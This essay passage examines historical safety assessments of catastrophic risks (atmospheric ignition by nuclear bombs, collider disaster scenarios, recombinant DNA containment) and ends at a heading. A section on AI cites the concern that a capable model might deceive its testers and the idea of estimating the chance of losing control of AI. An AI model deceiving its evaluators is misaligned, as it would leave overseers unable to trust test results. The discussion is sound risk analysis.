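*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how the burning air would gain and lose heat. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, fragments fly out and share their energy with other nuclei, which heats the air. The nuclei also pass some energy to electrons, which at these temperatures have come loose from their atoms. These electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to the X-rays, so they carry energy out of the burning region and cool it.

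The rate of heating for each nitrogen nucleus is

½ × n × σ × v × Q,

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume of air, σ (the cross section) is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, v is their average relative speed, and Q is the energy from each reaction. The half is there because every reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ. The three physicists therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". For σ they took the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which amounts to assuming that every collision energetic enough to bring two nuclei together makes them fuse. For Q they took 17.7 MeV, the yield when the products are magnesium and a helium nucleus, although many collisions would end in ways that release less. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a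 unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 12 billion degrees.)

The calculation's "safety factor" was the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. It is very large at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. Under the calculation's assumptions, fusion near that temperature would give each nucleus roughly 1.3 MeV every microsecond, and radiation would remove roughly 2.1 MeV. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even with the uncertain inputs set at their most dangerous values.

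This result does not depend on the size of the bomb. Three years later Oppenheimer's committee advised that the hydrogen bomb's power had no limit, but by this calculation even a bomb of unlimited power could not make nitrogen burn in a self-sustaining way. The physicists had given strong reason to think that there was no D, the level of power at which this catastrophe would become possible, so nobody needed to know C, the most powerful bomb that people could ever build.

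Their other argument did depend on the size of the bomb. A helium nucleus from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose its fastest particles before they had shared their energy. A ball of that radius contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to 10 MeV takes at least 6 × 10³² MeV. The first atomic bomb released about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, roughly a million times too little, and the physicists thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air this way. The largest bomb ever exploded, the 50-megaton Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released less than 1/400 of the energy needed to heat that ball. If nitrogen fused into carbon and oxygen instead, the heavier fragments would stop within about 7 metres, so a much smaller ball would be enough, but that reaction releases less energy.

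The argument about volume weakens as bombs grow, and Teller was already planning much bigger ones. The physicists therefore included another source of cooling in their analysis. In a large ball of hot air, escaping X-rays would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one it modelled. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

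### Before and after the Trinity test

The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, about thirteen months before LA-602, but people often get these dates wrong. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, an online essay, puts the report six months before the test. This mistake makes it seem that the physicists called for further work and then exploded the bomb without waiting for that work.

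In July 1945 the physicists had an earlier version of the calculation. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, but the report is known only from later references. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, an official account written just after the war, record that the project gave the question "the most careful attention" in its early period. Using the largest cross sections that theory allowed, the physicists found that energy losses exceeded gains at any temperature, and by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV. That temperature was about 100 times higher than the one at which they expected a hydrogen bomb's fuel to start burning, and a fission bomb would be cooler still. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that "science and common sense" had ruled ignition out.

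Bethe told Horgan that at the time of the test he was completely certain the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would. When the flash lasted much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

Three months later Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions of 1945 had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive for making it look safe by comparison. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that at the time of Trinity there were indeed no experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure this, and its physicists found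 smaller values than the one in LA-602. By then the United States had relied on LA-602's upper limit for years without a measurement of its weakest input. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, calls Teller's estimate crude but thinks the limit was most likely a reliable one.

In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated what it would take to set the planet alight. They found that an ocean could burn if it had 20 times as much deuterium as the real one and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in it, with 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. They found no conditions under which the Earth's actual air or sea would burn.

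### Three in a million

The best-known number from this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 article in a Sunday newspaper supplement about a conversation with Compton, not from LA-602. In her account, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the work went on after calculation put the chance slightly lower.

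Bethe rejected this, writing in 1976 that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview really took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number has also changed in the retelling, and Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

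A calculation like the one in LA-602 could not have produced a probability of ignition, because a safety factor of 1.6 only compares two flows of energy. Turning it into a probability would require an estimate of how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake. Bethe's "impossible" also leaves out the chance of a mistake, since it describes what follows if the physics is right.

### A reaction that the designers ignored

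Los Alamos physicists did make a serious mistake about fusion nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons. The bomb produced 15 megatons, two and a half times the top of that range. Fallout contaminated the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

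The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, and that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would not. But as The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains, neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into helium and tritium. Tritium is a very energetic fusion fuel.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats Castle Bravo as a warning about the earlier calculation on atmospheric ignition. By 1954 the scientists knew more about fusion and had spent much longer on this problem than on atmospheric ignition, yet they still made a major error. Ord adds that wartime secrecy prevented outside review of the ignition work, and that the people who did it had reasons to want the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that a separate team could have analysed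 the problem independently, and a "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict what would happen, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating the worst case. If the designers had overestimated every uncertain danger, they would have counted lithium-7 as fuel and predicted a much higher yield.

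But exaggeration protects only against errors in the quantities that people think to include. Wiescher and Langanke mention a reaction that LA-602 left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. It posed no danger of ignition, though nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. If the physicists had overlooked a more energetic reaction, their whole comparison of energy gains and losses could have been wrong. The argument about volume gave them some protection against such an oversight, because a bomb that cannot heat enough air cannot ignite the atmosphere even if the estimate of the fusion rate is too low.

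### The analogy with AI

Some writers on AI cite Trinity as an earlier case of a few people risking everyone's lives. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the last sentence of LA-602 with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Häggström writes that the people in charge went ahead in both cases. The parallel fails for Trinity because that sentence was written after the test. It works better for the years after 1946, when the United States kept testing bombs although nobody had measured the fusion rate.

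The two reports' conclusions also differ in scope. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued that the fire would die out at any temperature, so their conclusion also covered bombs that nobody had yet built. OpenAI reported that one model probably didn't have an ability yet, and we can infer little about later models from that.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies building superintelligence to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it (PC Gamer, *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*).

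In August 2026, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on an open letter about pacing AI development. Zhao feared that competition with China would push developers to take excessive risks, and compared them to the Manhattan Project scientists, who "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway. A critic replied online that the worry had been about nitrogen, and that the physicists had ruled it out by calculation before the test.

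The critic is right about the order of events, but also put the probability of disaster at zero, which is more than LA-602 claimed. Zhao's point about rivalry still holds. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they decided to press ahead while others checked the danger. However, the results of that check were reassuring and came well before there was a bomb to explode.

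Nobody knows how to do the equivalent check for AI. Konopinski could do his because established theory limited each quantity in the energy balance. The size of a nucleus set the largest plausible cross section, and the masses of the nuclei fixed the energy of each reaction. The electrical forces between nuclei were, as Hawkins and colleagues wrote, among the best understood phenomena in physics. The condition for catastrophe was also exact: energy gains had to exceed losses.

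No theory of AI provides limits like these. Developers can measure the computing power a model uses and its test scores, but no accepted law connects those measurements to a loss of control. Even where there is a physical limit, there is no known danger threshold to compare it with. The supply of chips, for example, limits how many copies of a model can run at once, but nobody knows how many copies would be dangerous, or whether the number matters.

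Testing can fill only part of this gap. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers. Physicists had no such worry about nitrogen. Any probability given for losing control of AI would therefore rest largely on judgement, whereas LA-602 could make its case without stating one.

The lack of a theory is not itself evidence of danger. When Teller first asked his question, none of the physicists in the room had a calculation showing that the air would not burn, even though it could not. But it took only a few people's work to find that out, three years before anyone had a bomb to test. AI developers are building more capable systems while the corresponding question about those systems is still open.

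## The fear that particle colliders would destroy the Earth

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them head-on. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at energies that no laboratory had reached with such heavy particles. After a letter in *Scientific American* and some alarming headlines, the laboratory's director asked four physicists whether the machine could destroy the planet. Their report became *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues. Similar fears arose in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was finishing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

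### Three feared mechanisms

One fear was that a collision would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A black hole forms when enough mass occupies a small enough space, specifically when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where M is the mass, R is the radius of the region that holds it, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues calculated this ratio for a collision between gold nuclei, assuming that all the energy was in the smallest region the collision could define, and got only about 10⁻²².

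Another fear concerned empty space. Physicists think the vacuum can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or solid, and ours may not be the one with the lowest energy. If so, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The physicists gave most of their attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Some theorists have suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, becoming larger and briefly positive. It might then capture electrons, become negative again and attract another nucleus. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy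 our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), this could continue until the whole Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster:

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk without outside pressure.
- Very small strangelets must last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter, because a collision could produce only small ones.
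- A collision between heavy nuclei must be able to produce one.
- The stable form of strange matter must have a negative charge. Electrons would surround a positive strangelet and shield it from other nuclei.

The physicists thought each condition unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter, and surface effects should make small lumps fall apart. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Collisions are also far too hot for such fragile objects, and the physicists compared making a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace.

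They also estimated how rare a dangerous strangelet would be. Nearly every collision produces a nucleus of two particles. Data from earlier experiments suggested that each additional proton or neutron makes a lump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it about five times rarer again. A negatively charged strangelet the size of 20 protons and neutrons has 18 more particles than that nucleus and contains 22 strange quarks, so about one in 10⁴⁶ collisions would produce one (0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²²). Brookhaven planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years.

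Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would reliably stop a dangerous strangelet from growing once it existed, and of no upper limit on its size. Since they could not rule out that it would destroy the whole Earth, they had to argue that the growth would never start.

### Collisions in nature

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei, that have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to test the fear of vacuum decay. They counted the collisions in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. If any of those collisions had tipped the vacuum into a lower-energy state, the change would already have reached us.

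This method gives an estimate of about 10⁴⁷ past collisions comparable to Brookhaven's, none of which destroyed us. If each had a chance p of causing vacuum decay, we would expect 10⁴⁷p disasters, so p is unlikely to be much above 10⁻⁴⁷. Brookhaven planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the chance that the collider would cause vacuum decay is unlikely to be much above 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

That figure is based on the assumption that collisions between iron nuclei are comparable to collisions between gold nuclei. Gold and similarly heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about 10¹⁰ times rarer. If only collisions between these heavier nuclei count, the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still tiny.

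Bounds on strangelets are much weaker. The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic rays strike the iron in its soil directly, and it has survived for billions of years. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at high speed and may break up before it stops. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. Dar and colleagues pointed out that if collisions produce only strangelets that move slowly relative to the colliding pair, the Moon's survival is no evidence that the Brookhaven collider is safe.

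They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. But a strangelet that decayed after, say, a second could start growing at Brookhaven, while one produced in space would decay long before any star formed.

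The bounds also depend on which natural collisions count as comparable. These are the figures from the two papers for the chance of a disaster over Brookhaven's ten years:

| Evidence | Collisions counted | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron with iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Moon | Gold with iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Moon | Iron with iron, Brookhaven energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Moon | Gold with iron, Brookhaven energy | None |
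| Stars | Iron with iron, lower energy | 10⁻²¹ |
| Stars | Very heavy nuclei, Brookhaven energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the lower-energy figures because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for further gaps. Iron might be a poor substitute for gold. Strangelets in space might turn into something harmless when they absorbed hydrogen, the most common element there, but not when they absorbed heavier nuclei on Earth. Or they might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues had assumed.

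The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A short lifetime would not undermine the Moon bound, because a strangelet in lunar soil would have as much time to act as one at Brookhaven. The evidence from stars does not depend on a strangelet's speed after hitting the Moon. Both bounds would fail only if at least two unfavorable assumptions about the physics were true.

### How small is small enough?

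Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, also asked whether the bounds would be reassuring even if they were correct. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2004), he multiplied them by the world's population of about six billion. The main bound from stars, 2 × 10⁻⁸, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from the Moon, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people.

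This multiplication is the ordinary way to calculate an expected loss, though Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound from stars, called it "absurd". The result is easy to misread, because 120 is the most that this evidence allows and the true number may well be zero. Kent stressed this difference between a bound and an estimate, and argued that someone who relies on the bound *alone* should be willing to proceed even if the risk were as high as the bound permits.

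By that standard, the early reassurances were badly wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, one dangerous strangelet would be expected in that time, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

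Kent later guessed why the Brookhaven physicists wrote this. On their early figures, if a disaster at Brookhaven were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been practically zero, about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Its survival therefore rules out only a near-certain disaster, though it looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster at Brookhaven were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving.

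For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which call for reducing the chance of an accident that might kill about five people to less than one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². Some physicists had proposed a looser test, which accepted any risk smaller than the chance of extinction by asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that people are not entitled to add an avoidable danger just because they already face a natural one they can't prevent.

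Jaffe and colleagues had already removed the reassuring descriptions of the bounds in May 2000, after earlier criticism from Kent. In their revised report, they declined to say what risk would be acceptable, acknowledged that special assumptions could invalidate the bounds on strangelets, and based the case for safety mainly on theory. Kent accepted the revision as good science but objected that officials had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the first version.

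### "No limit is possible"

Jaffe and colleagues had a general answer to people who searched for ways around the bounds: "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". This is a direct reply to the no-known-ceiling argument. A critic who may assume any physics can remove the upper bound on the harm from any experiment, or even from boiling a kettle. The lack of a bound then comes from the critic's assumptions and is not evidence about the collider.

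They also pointed out that refuting a bound does not make a disaster more likely. Even if the Moon's survival turns out to be irrelevant, the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist are as strong as before.

This is a good answer to arbitrary assumptions, but it doesn't settle which assumptions are arbitrary. Jaffe and colleagues called the pattern of strangelet production that would invalidate the Moon bound "bizarre". They were less dismissive of the short-lived strangelet that would invalidate the bound from stars. Such a strangelet would need to last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds, near the upper end of their estimates.

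Kent argued that physicists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true, and that science would be very slow otherwise, but that 1% is alarmingly high when the planet is at stake. He added that every bound on the risk depends on theoretical assumptions as well as data. Nobody can be more confident in a bound than in its assumptions, so it seems better to ask how likely each assumption is to fail than to sort them into respectable and poor ones.

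### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Likewise, when Bethe called catastrophe "simply impossible", he set only that probability to zero.

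Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

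One in a thousand is a plausible rate for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals attract. The argument from supernovae has about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into failures of theory, of the model that applies the theory to the case, and of calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactive heat, and the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test used a model that left out a reaction. As for calculation, hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1–2% of the time.

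Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a flawed argument might as easily have overstated the danger as understated it. But when a report gives a probability as low as one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so allowing for a flawed argument raises the estimate. The same reasoning would lower an estimate extremely close to certainty.

Another objection is that no argument is perfectly reliable, so the doubt can never go away. They reply that it can shrink. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The remaining doubt may be small enough to accept, given the stakes. They also say that their method doesn't forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it is safe, but without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to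 end the world.

P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues use the LHC as an example. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X given not A) must be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument. Such an argument may exist for strangelets, because even if the reasoning about the Moon and stars failed, a disaster would still require all four unlikely conditions to hold. But one deep error in the theory of quarks could mean that several of them hold at once.

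In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a real flaw in the safety argument, which treated survival as stronger evidence than it is. Nobody could observe a universe in which their own planet or vacuum had already been destroyed, so observers would find that they had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year. This bound is vastly weaker than the original one on vacuum decay, but it still supports the conclusion that the risk is very small.

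### The review of the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, used the same comparison with nature. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ proton collisions. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of equal or greater collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and the stars of the visible universe about 10³¹. Ellis and colleagues concluded that vacuum decay was no danger.

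Black holes needed more care than they had at Brookhaven. In 2001 theorists had shown that if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. As with strangelets, a cosmic ray would send them flying, while a collider might leave some moving slowly. Ellis and colleagues answered in layers:

- Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Physicists widely expect this radiation but have never observed it directly.
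- If the holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both bodies still exist.
- If the holes were stable and also neutral, they could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. In theories where the holes grow quickly, they would have destroyed such stars long ago. In the others, they would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

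Ord and colleagues examined this approach in a longer paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. They praised it because each argument covers the case in which the one before it fails. They still thought the review should not settle the question, since nobody had estimated the chance that all the arguments were flawed.

The LHC reviewers could use results from Brookhaven's weaker collider to reduce the uncertainty about whether the LHC would make strangelets. Collisions at Brookhaven had produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, hot enough to melt strangelets. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, had followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei, which supported using iron on the Moon as a stand-in for gold. LHC collisions would be at least as hot and would have fewer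 protons and neutrons in the region where a strangelet might form, so they should make strangelets even less often. Both colliders went on to run for years without harm.

### Judging the case in court

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued to stop it, but by 2009 no court had ruled on whether it was dangerous. CERN has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, and a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a case for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asked how an American judge might rule if a case reached the question of danger.

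Judges can forbid conduct that is merely risky. In 1946 a federal appeals court considered the case of a coal company whose digging might cause a landslide onto a railway. The court admitted that a deadly accident was improbable, but wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would let a mere possibility stop almost anything, but the judges were considering a specific mechanism, and landslides are a familiar result of digging under a mountain.

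The usual ways of assessing a risk fail when the alleged harm is the end of the world. A judge cannot check the physics, and Johnson notes that every expert has a personal stake, either in a career or in staying alive. Weighing costs and benefits is no easier, because if the loss of the Earth counts as infinite, the expected loss is zero when the probability is zero but infinite when it is even one in a trillion.

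Giving extinction a finite value hardly makes the results more stable. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a one-in-10-million chance of disaster per year, and found that the Brookhaven collider would be a net loss to society of about $100 million. Johnson changed the assumed value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and the yearly benefit of the research from $250 million to $350 million, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

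Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety claim instead of its physics. They could ask whether the underlying theory is new or unsettled, how likely the work is to contain errors, whether groupthink might have affected the researchers, and whether they had a stake in the answer. He is wary of taking this too far. He says the argument that scientists may be wrong about the LHC because they were once wrong about the Sun "proves too much", since it would discredit all of science.

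Johnson thought CERN's position looked weak on these tests, though he left open whether a judge should stop the machine. Physicists had said in 1999 that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes, but in 2001 theorists found a way that one might. CERN's safety case relied on Hawking radiation in 2003, and the physicist William Unruh questioned the theory behind it in 2004. By 2008 the main argument concerned white dwarfs. This history is a fair reason to distrust claims of "zero risk". It is weaker evidence of danger, because CERN's reviewers kept the argument from Hawking radiation and added others that would hold even if it failed. The later arguments also relied more on stars that astronomers can observe.

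### Why a bound was available

Physicists could set bounds because similar collisions had already happened naturally in enormous numbers, and because a disaster would have left traces that people could look for. They could use this evidence only because they had a stated mechanism for the disaster. Without a description of what a strangelet would do, nobody would have known that the Moon's survival was evidence of safety, or that it was weaker evidence if strangelets emerged at high speed. The bounds were strongest where the natural and artificial collisions were most alike. A bubble of new vacuum would spread at the speed of light however fast the colliding particles were moving, so the difference in speed that weakened the strangelet bounds did not affect the bounds on this risk.

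None of this required a limit on how powerful colliders could become. Hut and Rees found that even proton collisions above 10⁸ TeV, about seven million times the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, have happened often enough in nature to count as safe. This was evidence that D, the energy at which vacuum decay becomes possible, is far above what any machine we can now build could reach, even though nobody knew C, the highest energy that people will ever reach. A collider beyond that range would need a new argument, as does a technology such as advanced AI, because nothing comparable has been tested in nature.

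## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice restrained their own research for fear that an organism might spread out of control, before anyone had measured any harm. In 1974 they worried about bacteria carrying DNA from other species. Since 2024 many have worried about bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, which nobody has yet built.

Because living things reproduce, the size of a release does not limit the harm it could cause. A bacterium that divided every hour would have more than a billion descendants after 30 hours if nothing stopped it. Normally, food runs out, predators eat the bacteria, and immune systems kill those that enter a body. With both recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, biologists had to ask whether these checks would still work on the new organism.

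### The letter of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA into pieces, join pieces from different species and put the resulting "recombinant DNA" into bacteria, which copied it when they divided. The usual carrier was a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved the plan after colleagues objected.

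In their July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The group also advised caution, though not a halt, in putting animal DNA into bacteria.

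The eleven signatories could not predict what the new molecules would do, but they described how harm might occur. *E. coli* lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so foreign DNA might pass from a laboratory strain into many kinds of organism. They called this a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and admitted that the pause would delay worthwhile work, or even end some of it. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. They asked for an international meeting early the next year to review the question.

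According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium but all of them observed it, and it was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* cites a partial precedent from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

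### Containment by degrees

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should resume under safeguards. They proposed matching each experiment to one of four levels of containment:

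| Level | Intended for | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be slight | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem no more harmful than the old | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Work that may produce a significantly harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
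| High | Work whose product could do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

The new idea was for geneticists to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that any that escaped would die out. Berg and colleagues expected this to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They still wanted scientists to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

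Some of the gradings relied on the kind of evidence that physicists later used for colliders. Minimal containment was enough for combining DNA from two species of bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature, because similar combinations had presumably arisen many times before. DNA from warm-blooded animals needed moderate containment because it might include hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues called all these gradings provisional, and wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in.

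In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into detailed rules for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. They graded biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. An EK3 strain had to meet the same standard in tests on living animals or people. Researchers could trade one type of containment for the other. To clone random fragments of human or monkey DNA, they needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

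The guidelines kept Asilomar's list of forbidden experiments and added others, including any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. The EK2 standard helps explain the limit of ten litres. A dense culture contains about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres contain about 10¹³. If one in 10⁸ survived a spill, about 100,000 would be left, compared with about ten after a spill of one millilitre.

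### What the tests found

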